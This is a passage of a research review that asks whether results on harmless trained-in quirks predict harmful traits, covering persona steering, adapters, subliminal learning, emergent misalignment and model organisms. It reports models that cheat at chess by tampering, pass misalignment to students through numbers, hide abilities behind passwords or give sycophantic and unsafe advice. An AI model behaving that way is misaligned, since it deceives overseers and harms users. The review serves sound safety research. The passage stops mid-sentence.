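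The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits and again found a main direction that separated the assistant's traits from discouraged ones. They also compared the traits with the assistant axis, which runs from the average role to the default assistant. In Qwen 3 32B, "transparent" and "grounded" lay towards the assistant end, and "subversive" and "dramatic" towards the other. Being transparent is close to a value and being dramatic is closer to a style, so the axis does not separate values from styles.

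Steering models moderately away from the assistant persona made them more willing to take on other identities, and steering them further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* reports that keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses without making the models less capable.

Some popular arbitrary styles may therefore be less neutral than they look. "Poetic" was among the traits least like the default assistant in Gemma, and "pirate" was among the least similar roles in Qwen. Training a model to write poetry or talk like a pirate might weaken the assistant persona, which could affect its behaviour. Experimenters could measure the angle between a proposed style's vector and the assistant axis, and choose a style whose vector is nearly perpendicular to the axis.

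A steering vector may also work less well when the model takes on a different persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, extracted trait vectors from models playding various personas, not only the default assistant. The vector for a given trait, such as assertiveness, differed between personas. Larger differences were associated with differences in how well the vectors steered the model and how well probes detected the trait.

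Arbitrary traits would help explain this result. The vector for assertiveness may differ between a pirate and a lawyer because they assert themselves differently, but writing in capitals is the same behaviour for both. If the vector for capitals also differed between them, the cause would more likely be how the model represents personas than what the trait means for each one.

A model's resistance to a trait could also affect how easily it can be steered. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors to audit open-weight models because prompting alone does not reveal which behaviours a model hides or resists. Developers have little reason to train a model to resist writing in capitals, so a steering strength that produces capitals may be too low to produce malice.

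### Scaling, inverting and combining adapters

Researchers can multiply a LoRA correction, called an adapter, by a number or add it to another adapter. If ΔWₖ is the change that instils trait k, the new weights are

W′ = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …

where each λ sets the strength of one trait and a negative value should reverse it. *Personality Vector* (2025) did this with the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. *Persona Cartography* (2026) used adapters for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, training one to amplify each trait and one to suppress it.

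Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than the other traits. When the researchers combined an adapter that suppressed conscientiousness with one that amplified extraversion, Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same on each trait as it had with that trait's adapter alone. In a test that gave Gemma 3 27B impossible problems, reversing the neuroticism amplifier made the model express less frustration, much as the trained suppressor did.

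This can work for small changes because each adapter's effect is roughly proportional to its λ, while the interaction between two adapters depends on the product λ₁λ₂, which is even smaller. The interaction matters at larger strengths. Llama's general knowledge was much more likely to degrade once the combined strength exceeded that of about two ordinary adapters.

This argument applies to any trait, including capitals, but an arbitrary trait is a poor test of inversion. Llama's openness score was 2 on a scale from −4 to 4, so an adapter could move it either way. But a model almost never mentions bees by default, which makes the new trait easy to detect but leaves no room to observe its suppression. Researchers could get around this by first training the model to mention bees about half the time, or by measuring small changes in the probability of the word.

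There is less evidence on adapters for pure styles. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a reviewer assessed an AI-written study of weight changes for five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. When capacity was matched, working with weights was no better than working with activations, and the results did not extend to ten traits. The reviewer also wanted a control fine-tuned on general instructions.

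In *Persona Cartography*, a control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone had almost as much effect as the agreeableness amplifier on how often Llama wrongly apologised after a user's mistaken objection. An adapter trained to produce a dull, countable style would be a useful second control. If it also increased false apologies, the training procedure would be a more likely cause than agreeableness.

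### Can capitals tell us anything about honesty?

Writing in capitals is a property of the text alone, whereas honesty depends on how the text relates to what the model represents as true. The same sentence can therefore be honest from one model and dishonest from another. A method that controls whether a model writes in capitals might affect only how the model chooses its words, not its honesty.

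*Steering at the Source* offers some support for this objection. If its heads barely affect factual content, the "evil" they control may be partly a speaking style. Hallucination is the closest of the six traits to dishonesty, and in Qwen it was the only one that responded most to steering at layer 19 instead of layer 20. This is only one trait in one model, and hallucination is not necessarily dishonest.

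Results from the adapters suggest that personality and values are not fully separate. In *Persona Cartography*, making Llama less agreeable also made it more compliant with harmful requests. Amplifying agreeableness and conscientiousness together made jailbreaks less successful, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. However, the researchers defined agreeableness to include altruism, so the trait was not purely stylistic.

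O'Brien and colleagues separated styles from misalignment, and Tan and colleagues used a similar method to separate writing in Spanish from writing in capital letters, which are both styles. Inoculation can apparently separate two traits whether or not the model represents them in different ways, so O'Brien and colleagues' result does not show whether arbitrary traits can be steered in the same way as loaded ones.

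Dubiński and colleagues' experiment on lying could offer a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that told it to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. Under the same prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. With the GPT-4.1 answers, prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misalignment. These figures measure broad misalignment, not how often the model lied.

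The same training data also contains an arbitrary style. The researchers had discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", to make the answers differ slightly from the model's usual output. The system prompt mentioned wrong answers but not this habit. If inoculation works the same way on style and honesty, the model should still avoid these words in ordinary conversations but lie only when given the system prompt. Testing this would only require counting words that begin with "a" and checking some trivia answers.

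## Do findings about harmless traits hold for harmful ones?

Few researchers have run the same procedure on a harmless trait and a harmful one. The best-known exception is the 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues that discovered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on text that the teacher generated but that is unrelated to the trait. They tested both a teacher that loved owls and one that was misaligned. Most other comparisons combine experiments that also differ in their models and measures, so it is easier to tell whether two effects are in the same direction than whether they are equally large.

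### Owls and malice in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues started with a teacher, a model they had given a trait through fine-tuning or a system prompt such as "You love owls". As in Tan and colleagues' later owl experiment, the teacher wrote lists of random numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on them. They first filtered out anything that might refer to the trait. They also trained a control student on numbers from a model without the trait. The student of the owl-loving teacher came to prefer owls. As Askin and colleagues recount, students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned, whether trained on its numbers, its code or its written-out reasoning.

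Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the animal result on Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 number lists per animal. The effect varied by animal, and students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became *less* likely than the control to name those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B.

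Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of completions, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A favourite politician is not a harmful trait, but it carries more social meaning than a favourite animal, and van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that politicians have more distinctive representations inside the model. Safety training may also have contributed, since the control refused 20–25% of the questions about politicians and the trained students refused fewer. But even if every lost refusal had become an answer naming Trump, most of the rise would remain unexplained. The researchers did not repeat the test with a misaligned teacher.

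Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why the subject of the data might not matter. In a simplified version, student and teacher start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change εΔ. On an input x, the two models' outputs then differ by about εJ(x)Δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

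Δ_S = ηε · E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] Δ

where E is the average over the training inputs. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

⟨Δ, Δ_S⟩ = ηε · E[‖J(x)Δ‖²]

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher if the trait affects the outputs on these inputs. This holds whatever the inputs are about, and whether Δ stands for owls or malice. But the argument covers only the direction the weights move. A student with thorough safety training may have to move much further before it expresses malice than before it names a different animal.

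### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

The argument assumes that both models start from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues' experiments seemed to support this. For example, a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this assumption more finely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small Pythia models, which come in versions that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. For each combination of teacher and student, they tried many training settings and counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

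| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance, so the effect does not require shared initial weights. Without them, it is usually tiny but occasionally large. In one run where both properties differed, the animal's probability rose by 61 points. Transfer between two models was sometimes much stronger in one direction than in the other, and some pretraining checkpoints made good teachers but poor students.

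Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, all in base models. A company that trains its model on another company's output would want to know whether misalignment can also pass between unrelated models. The animal results suggest that it can in principle, but they give little idea of how strong the effect would be, because a finished chat model has safety training that a base model lacks.

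### How the numbers carry a trait

An early explanation was token entanglement. Because of how a model computes its output probabilities, raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of some unrelated number, and training on that number may then raise the probability of "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues found that students still learned the preference when trained only on tokens without such a link. They traced most of the signal to a small set of divergence tokens. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) explain in *Subliminal Steering* that these are the points in a text where teachers with different traits would write different things. A list of random numbers has many points where several continuations are about equally likely, so even a slight bias can determine which one a teacher writes.

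Divergence tokens show where the signal is. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how that signal reaches the student. They computed a vector for each model. The teacher's vector is the average change in its activations when its system prompt names the trait, and the student's is the average change produced by fine-tuning. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. When the researchers restored the student's activations along its vector to their original values, more than half of the preference disappeared.

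They also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer by adding each teacher vector to the untrained model. Students tended to acquire a preference more strongly when the vector produced a stronger preference in the untrained model (a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and the students did not learn to prefer those animals. Even random vectors left a trace in students' activations, but those vectors had no meaning that the model could express.

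If this is right, a trait transfers well when the model already has a direction that produces it. Malice should then transfer at least as easily as a preference for owls, since models represent malice early in pretraining and steering with its vector usually works. An invented habit might transfer less well than either. These predictions are uncertain because Tang and colleagues found that, in their Pythia models, the strength of the teacher's preference accounted for most of the link between steering and transfer. After they adjusted for that strength, steering no longer helped to predict which preferences transferred.

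A single vector also can't explain everything that students learn. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of a task that no pretraining text could have taught, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary requests, with every digit removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A steering vector optimised for the task did as well as the student on inputs within the teacher's training range, but only about a third as well on inputs outside it.

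Learning this arbitrary skill took a richer training signal than learning a love of owls does. The student had to match the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. When the student trained only on the words the teacher had written, it learned to answer with four numbers, but the numbers were no better than guesses.

### Sending harmful traits through the same channel

*Beyond Owls* includes one arbitrary rule and one kind of misbehaviour that passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The arbitrary rule was to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, on 20.2% with new female names, and never with male names. The misbehaviour was cheating in a chess game that the model could win only by tampering, for instance by overwriting the position.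 Students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers.

The harmful trait had the larger effect, but the experiments differed in too many ways for this to be strong evidence that harmfulness matters. In the chess experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a larger model and gave its teacher the trait by steering instead of fine-tuning. A tendency to cheat in one game is also simpler than a rule that links a language to a class of names.

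Morgulis and Hewitt came closer to a fair comparison. In each of four models, they tried to transmit preferences for nine animals and a tendency to say eight phrases, most of them harmful or false, such as "You should rob a store". When they used a system prompt to give the teacher each target, the animal preferences transferred clearly in only one model and the phrases did not transfer. They then trained a steering vector to make the teacher produce each target and had the steered teacher write the numbers. Both kinds of target transferred more reliably this way, although results still varied between models and random seeds.

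The phrases became more probable but remained unlikely, even though the numbers contained a clear signal for them. When the researchers trained a new steering vector only on the numbers, it closely resembled the original, almost as much for phrases as for animals. They conclude that the student's earlier training, including its safety training, stops it from expressing what it has learned. This is plausible, but the phrases were also longer than the animals' names and much stranger as answers. One of them, "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", is false rather than harmful. Testing harmless phrases of the same length would have shown whether harmfulness made a difference.

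Morgulis and Hewitt describe earlier results on general misalignment as diffuse and modest. Askin and colleagues found much larger effects by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful advice or critiques on medicine or sport, then used it as a teacher on harmless prompts. A second model removed any answer that looked misaligned. The teacher gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

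| Prompts used to train the student | Student copies the teacher's text | Student matches the teacher's full next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General requests on many topics | 57.6% | 71.5% |
| Maths problems | 25.6% | 31.8% |

Slightly bad advice that the filter missed may explain some of the effect of the general requests. That is less likely with maths, where misalignment rates were lower but still about four times the original model's. In another test, the text was correct solutions to the maths problems, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each token. The student's misalignment still rose to 21.8%. Damage from fine-tuning probably does not explain these results, because aligned teachers brought misaligned students back to about their original level.

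The transmitted misalignment was also more specific than "diffuse" suggests. A student whose teacher had learned harmful medical tutoring misbehaved in 61.5% of medical tutoring conversations, even though it trained on responses from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the rate was 5.0%. The teacher largely determined where the student misbehaved, and the training data affected how much.

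Harmless and harmful traits can therefore both transfer through data that seems unrelated to them. One could have correctly predicted from the owl experiments that misalignment would transfer this way, but not how strongly, and the owl results are unreliable across models. A cleaner comparison would use one model, one way of producing the teachers and one kind of data, with teachers whose traits were equally strong before the transfer.

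### Two harmful personas on a straight line

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* asks how often a model shows a trait outside the subject it was trained on. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on one subject, such as medical advice, with widely varying settings. Let p_in be a trained model's expression rate on that subject and p_out its rate on another. They found that

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

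where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The slope β measures how fast the trait spreads as the model learns it. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to half of the medical questions would also give them to 31% of the questions about home repairs. At 84% on the medical questions, the figure for home repairs would be 54%.

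We would expect such a line if fine-tuning raised a single underlying tendency, and an answer showed the trait whenever that tendency plus some normally distributed variation crossed a threshold. The threshold would differ between subjects, and a change in the tendency could have a larger effect in some subjects than in others.

Nearly the same line fitted all five models for a given pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the line. Developers who adjust these settings to reduce the spread of unsafe advice will usually also reduce what the model learns about the original subject.

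The study covers two personas, and both are loaded.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on | Medicine or extreme sports | Law or medicine |
| Also tested on | Cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs, social advice | Finance, security, sport |
| Median R² within one model | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Median R² for a model left out of the fit | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Effect of training only the last three layers | Shallower line than training only the first three | Almost none |

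R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. The last two rows show that the results differ between personas. For unsafe advice, the line predicts a new model's results less accurately. For example, when OLMo-3 was trained on extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. For sycophancy, p_out was about equal to p_in regardless of which layers the researchers trained.

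Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The prompts may also have helped. In their example sycophancy prompts, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief, whether about law or insulin. If the prompts on other subjects follow the same pattern, a new subject changes little about the situation. Unsafe advice has less uniform prompts. The researchers took its training questions from an existing dataset but had a model write most of the questions on other subjects.

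The study did not include a harmless persona, so it does not show whether capitals or talk of bees would follow the same kind of line. Earlier work on image and text classifiers found the same straight-line relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, and accuracy is neither a harmful trait nor a persona. The line may therefore be a general feature of how learned behaviour spreads, in which case a harmless trait would probably follow it too. The slope and the effect of the layers are harder to predict, because they differ even between the two loaded personas.

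A style that can be counted, such as writing in capitals, would be a useful third persona. A model can write in capitals on any subject, so if slopes depend mainly on how much opportunity a subject offers to show the trait, capitals should behave like sycophancy. If capitals instead spread less from the last layers than from the first, as unsafe advice does, malice could not be the reason for that pattern.

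### New models and new formats

A finding about one trait may also fail to carry over to another model, which makes comparisons across studies riskier. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this for prompts that ask a model to simulate a certain kind of person, rather than for characters trained into the assistant. They changed one attribute of the person at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured the change in the log odds of choosing answer A over answer B. They tested 57 attributes, before and after the models' post-training.

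The simplest prediction is that an attribute's effect in the trained model equals its effect in the base model times g, a multiplier shared by all attributes. This rule captured roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the squared size of the effects. Giving each attribute its own multiplier for each kind of question improved predictions by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and by less elsewhere. When these separate multipliers were taken from another model, with one adjustment for overall strength, they predicted worse than a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

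This need not conflict with the similar lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found across models, because they compared one trait across subjects, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared many attributes with one another. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that even if harmless traits respond more strongly to training than harmful ones in one model, the ranking may differ in another. However, their study does not compare harmless with harmful attributes, and most of the attributes it covers, such as age, work and daily habits, are neither.

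A May 2026 experiment tested whether trained-in personas persist when the format changes. Maiya and colleagues had previously fine-tuned three small chat models to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones, and trained a classifier to recognise the persona from a model's chat answers. The new experiment applied the classifier to emails that the models wrote as agents in ten of these personas. Each model was given a long list of instructions and called software tools until it sent the email. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 in the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09.

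Emails differ from chat answers even without tools, so the author later removed the agent instructions and asked the model only to draft the message. Most of the drop came from the agent setting and a smaller part from the email format. The classifier was trained only on chat, so it may overstate the loss if a persona sounds different in an email without being weaker.

Neither result provides much evidence about harmful characters. The author left out the misaligned persona because its weights were not openly available, and of the other ten, only sycophancy had an obvious connection to safety. We can't safely infer that malice also fades when a model works as an agent. A sarcastic tone has little to do with sending an email, but tools give an agent more ways to cause harm than a chatbot has.

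### Can harmless text produce a harmful character?

Training a model on harmless traits sometimes produces harmful ones. Tan and colleagues' finding that odd tastes misalign a model matches an earlier result from Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*. After fine-tuning on preferences for unpopular music, architecture and atmospheres, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to test for emergent misalignment. GPT-4o had given about 20% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. Subliminal learning cannot explain Woodruff's result, because the models that wrote the preferences were not misaligned. Woodruff varied the preferences and concluded that their unpopularity was the cause.

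Crude text has a similar but apparently weaker effect. For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) had Claude write 200 questions with correct but scatological answers, such as "Dog poo" when a user asks what they might find on a pavement. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano on these answers, then asked it the same eight test questions 200 times each. Most replies were harmless, but the model occasionally expressed a wish to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions produced fewer harmful replies. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, had asked for this control because fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause 1–2% misalignment on these questions.

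The control was not perfectly matched. At the start of training, the model's average loss was about 6 nats per token on the crude answers and 3 on the ordinary ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.25% and 5%. Both losses fell to about 1, so training on the crude answers changed the model more. Perhaps any text with a low enough initial probability would have misaligned it.

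A reader tested this by rewriting the answers in the language of non-dual spirituality, which denies that the self and the world are separate. One new answer was "Doctor, patient, and stool sample are one knowing examining itself". These answers were even more surprising to the model, with a starting loss of about 7 nats, but *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports that they did not cause emergent misalignment. Both datasets mention excrement, so neither the topic nor the surprise can be the whole explanation. A better explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would answer that way, and a mystic is unusual but not obviously malicious. These were quick experiments on a single small model, so they are worth repeating with several seeds.

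A change in a model's tone can easily look like a change in its values, as an experiment with swearing shows. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a researcher had a model add swear words to about 2,000 factual answers without changing their content, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. An automated judge rated many of the new model's replies as badly misaligned, including an accurate but foul-mouthed description of a seed vault, which scored 10 out of 100. Telling the judge to ignore bad language reduced this bias but did not remove it.

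The researcher then read the 75 replies with the lowest scores. Only a minority were clearly malicious, though the same model trained on the original, polite answers had produced no clearly malicious replies. The rest were rude, selfish or politically radical, or expressed odd wishes, such as obtaining the FBI's files on the Doors. All of them would suit a person who swears a lot. The training had created a new character, somewhat worse than the old one but far less malicious than the automated scores implied.

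Removing everything harmful from the training text is not enough to make a trait arbitrary. This complicates experiments that rely on silly traits, but it also means they can reveal associations that nobody would have thought to look for.

### The comparisons side by side

The table adds three comparisons from earlier experiments: inoculation prompting, artificial token worlds and *Story Imprinting*. Results for harmless and harmful traits agree most where researchers used similar procedures on both. Even there, they usually agree on the direction of an effect but not on its size or side effects.

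| Finding | Arbitrary or harmless result | Loaded or harmful result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits pass through unrelated data | Animal preferences and a rule about French pass through numbers | Misalignment passes through numbers, code and maths; cheating passes through numbers | Yes in direction; sizes are not comparable |
| Students express what they receive | Animal names often appear in answers | Harmful phrases gain probability but remain unlikely | Partly; the phrases are also longer |
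| Transfer is stronger with shared starting weights | Yes, though weak transfer occurs without them | No matching test with a misaligned teacher | Unknown |
| Rates inside and outside the training subject follow a probit line | Classification accuracy does; no harmless persona tested | Unsafe advice and sycophancy both do | Probably |
| Training only late layers limits the spread | No harmless persona tested | True of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy | Unknown; the loaded traits disagree |
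| Trained-in character weakens in agent tasks | Yes, on average over ten mostly harmless personas | Misaligned persona left out | Unknown |
| Naming a trait in training prompts suppresses it | Works for Spanish and for capitals | Works for misalignment, but similar prompts can bring it back | Yes for the main effect; less so for side effects |
| Narrow training spreads more by task than by topic | Yes, in token worlds | Yes, for harmful advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries | Yes |
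| The assistant picks up habits from characters in stories | Yes, and more from characters who resemble it | Sabotage carries over, but not tested with competing characters | Yes for the transfer; unknown for the role of resemblance |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment | Unpopular tastes and crude answers do; spiritual answers do not | Insecure code and wrong advice do | Only for some harmless text |

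## Do trained-in quirks resemble traits that arise in ordinary training?

To study an arbitrary trait, researchers first have to train it into a model, usually by briefly fine-tuning the model on data about little else. Developers train their own models on much broader mixtures of data. If narrow training has side effects, an experimenter could mistake them for part of how models normally acquire traits. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a property they want to study. In 2025 and 2026, several groups examined how well model organisms stand in for ordinary models. They mostly studied how a trait appears inside the model, so their results matter more for experiments on activations than for experiments that only measure behavior, such as how often a model mentions bees.

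### From model organism to target

The term "model organism" comes from biology. In the simplest case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), species A is a model for species B if A has a property that represents a feature of B. Philosophers disagree about what justifies drawing conclusions about B from A. Some compare the organism to a theoretical model, with a key that maps its features onto those of the target. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie see it as a sample from a larger population, from which biologists can extrapolate because they already know that the species share ancestors and mechanisms.

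A bee-talking model often starts from the same pretrained weights as an ordinary chat model, but its trait has a different history. Medical researchers face a similar gap, because they often choose an animal that shows the right symptoms even if the causes differ from those in people. Such an animal may be suitable for testing a drug that relieves the symptoms, but it is a poor guide to how people get the disease. The difference in cause matters for bee-talking models because researchers use them to find out how models get their traits.

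Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, describes the inference from one model to others as sampling. The population is all models with some property P, including models that nobody has built yet. Researchers pick one by choosing a starting model, training data and a training method, and hope to learn about the others from it. They may want severity, meaning that the model shows P strongly and reliably, or realism, meaning that P could emerge from plausible training and the model otherwise still behaves like one a company might release. Severity suits tests of safeguards, which should work even in a near-worst case, while realism suits attempts to understand P.

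Almost the only models with a quirk such as talking about bees are the ones experimenters build, and nobody needs to learn about others with that quirk. Researchers want to learn about models that acquire traits in training, so the training has to be realistic even if the trait isn't. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes models built directly to have a trait from models that acquire one after a natural change to a realistic training process. For the first kind, Ward recommends building the same trait in several independent ways. A result that appears every time is more likely to hold in the real case. Harmless quirks suit this test because researchers can install them repeatedly at little cost or risk.

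### Traces on unrelated text

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give three reasons for caution. Narrow data constrains only a little of a model's behaviour, so the rest can drift. The trained concept may also become salient everywhere. Slocum had seen models with implanted false facts bring them up in conversations only loosely related to those facts. Finally, what the model learns may fail when the context changes.

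A researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability until they see a password, replied that fragility had appeared in a small comparison with training from scratch. The researcher therefore guessed that their study had underestimated, by a factor of two to ten, how many examples it takes to restore a hidden ability.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured salience in 33 model organisms built from seven models. They ran each organism and its original on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

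δ̄ⱼ = mean over passages of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

They then used the model to convert δ̄ⱼ into likely tokens, and also used δ̄ⱼ to steer the organism. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of organism and the model.

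The researchers gave these activation results to a GPT-5 agent that could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace that the same method could detect.

The researchers' explanation is overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this explanation, they replaced the component of each organism's activations along δ̄ⱼ with the original model's values. The organisms then predicted their own fine-tuning data less well in all three models tested, and predicted ordinary text better in two of the three.

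This affects some uses of persona vectors more than others. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the activations in every context. A persona vector extracted from the fine-tuned model stays the same, because δ cancels:

(h̄⁺ + δ) − (h̄⁻ + δ) = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

However, the projection of any answer onto a persona vector v changes by ⟨δ, v⟩, whatever the answer is about. A model trained to talk about bees may therefore show a large shift along a bee direction even on prompts that would never lead it to mention bees. The shift would partly reflect the subject of the training data. The same could be true of the shifts that Chen and colleagues measured for evil and sycophancy, although those closely tracked changes in behaviour.

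This problem may affect the bee and crow stories less, because half of them contain no animal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that traces weaken when the training examples do not all share one concept. But every example was a story about someone seeking help, so a trace of that theme could remain.

### Three quirks and seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much depends on the way researchers install a quirk. They chose three harmless ones. The first is a belief in eight false facts about cakes, for instance that the butter should be frozen and the oven at 450°F. The second is a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the third is a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context. They installed each quirk in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, in four basic ways:

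- **Integrated training** repeats a stage of OLMo's own post-training, direct preference optimisation on about 378,000 pairs of answers. The researchers first altered or added up to 2.5% of the pairs so that the preferred answer showed the quirk.
- **Later preference training** applies the same kind of optimisation to a finished chat model, using pairs that show the quirk.
- **Transcripts** are conversations that show the quirk, used for supervised fine-tuning.
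- **Synthetic documents** are texts such as news articles and advertisements that embed the quirk indirectly.

They ran the last three both with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes seven methods. With some repeats, they trained 61 models.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, however it was trained. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until each version showed the quirk about as often as the integrated one. A language model judged answers to 435 prompts that should trigger the quirk and 1,000 that should not. The table gives OLMo's expression rates on the triggering prompts.

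| Quirk | Before training | Integrated training | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

On the other prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The submarine row omits the models trained on synthetic documents. The researchers excluded these models from the main results because an investigator could often guess the quirk from OLMo's ordinary output.

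This matching removes an obvious confound but introduces a smaller one, because two versions with equal rates usually had different learning rates and amounts of data. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the training objective from that of those settings.

The researchers also made 96 distilled models, each by training an untouched model on the answers of a teacher that had the quirk. Teacher and student always came from different model families, to avoid subliminal learning.

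They then tried to read the quirks from the models' activations in four ways. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering used the difference in activations between the organism and the model it was trained from. The logit lens converts activations directly into likely tokens, and the Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for differences between layers. For the oracle and steering, an investigator model had to guess the quirk without being told what it was, while for the two lenses, a judge was told the quirk and picked out the relevant tokens.

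Models that behaved alike differed widely in how readable their quirks were, and the ranking of training methods by readability varied from quirk to quirk. Most consistently, integrated training produced the least or second-least readable version under oracles and steering, and under the logit lens for every quirk except Italian food. Distillation lowered readability much further. Using oracles, investigators identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in trained models, 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers, and only 5.6% of the time when the teacher had learned its quirk through preference training. The researchers suggest that this is because fine-tuning data is often stylistically odd, whereas a student sees the quirk only in its teacher's usual style.

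Much of the variation appeared only when the investigator could compare the organism with the original model. Without that comparison, oracles did about equally well on every version of the Italian food quirk. The choice of method may therefore matter less to researchers who study a single finished model, but they are also less likely to find the quirk.

Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference to readability, at least for the cake quirk. Replacing OLMo with Gemma sometimes reordered the methods, and generating the submarine data in a different way usually made that quirk harder to read. Repeating one method with new seeds is therefore no substitute for trying other methods. If results vary between methods with a standard deviation of τ and between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the average over M methods with k seeds each has a variance of

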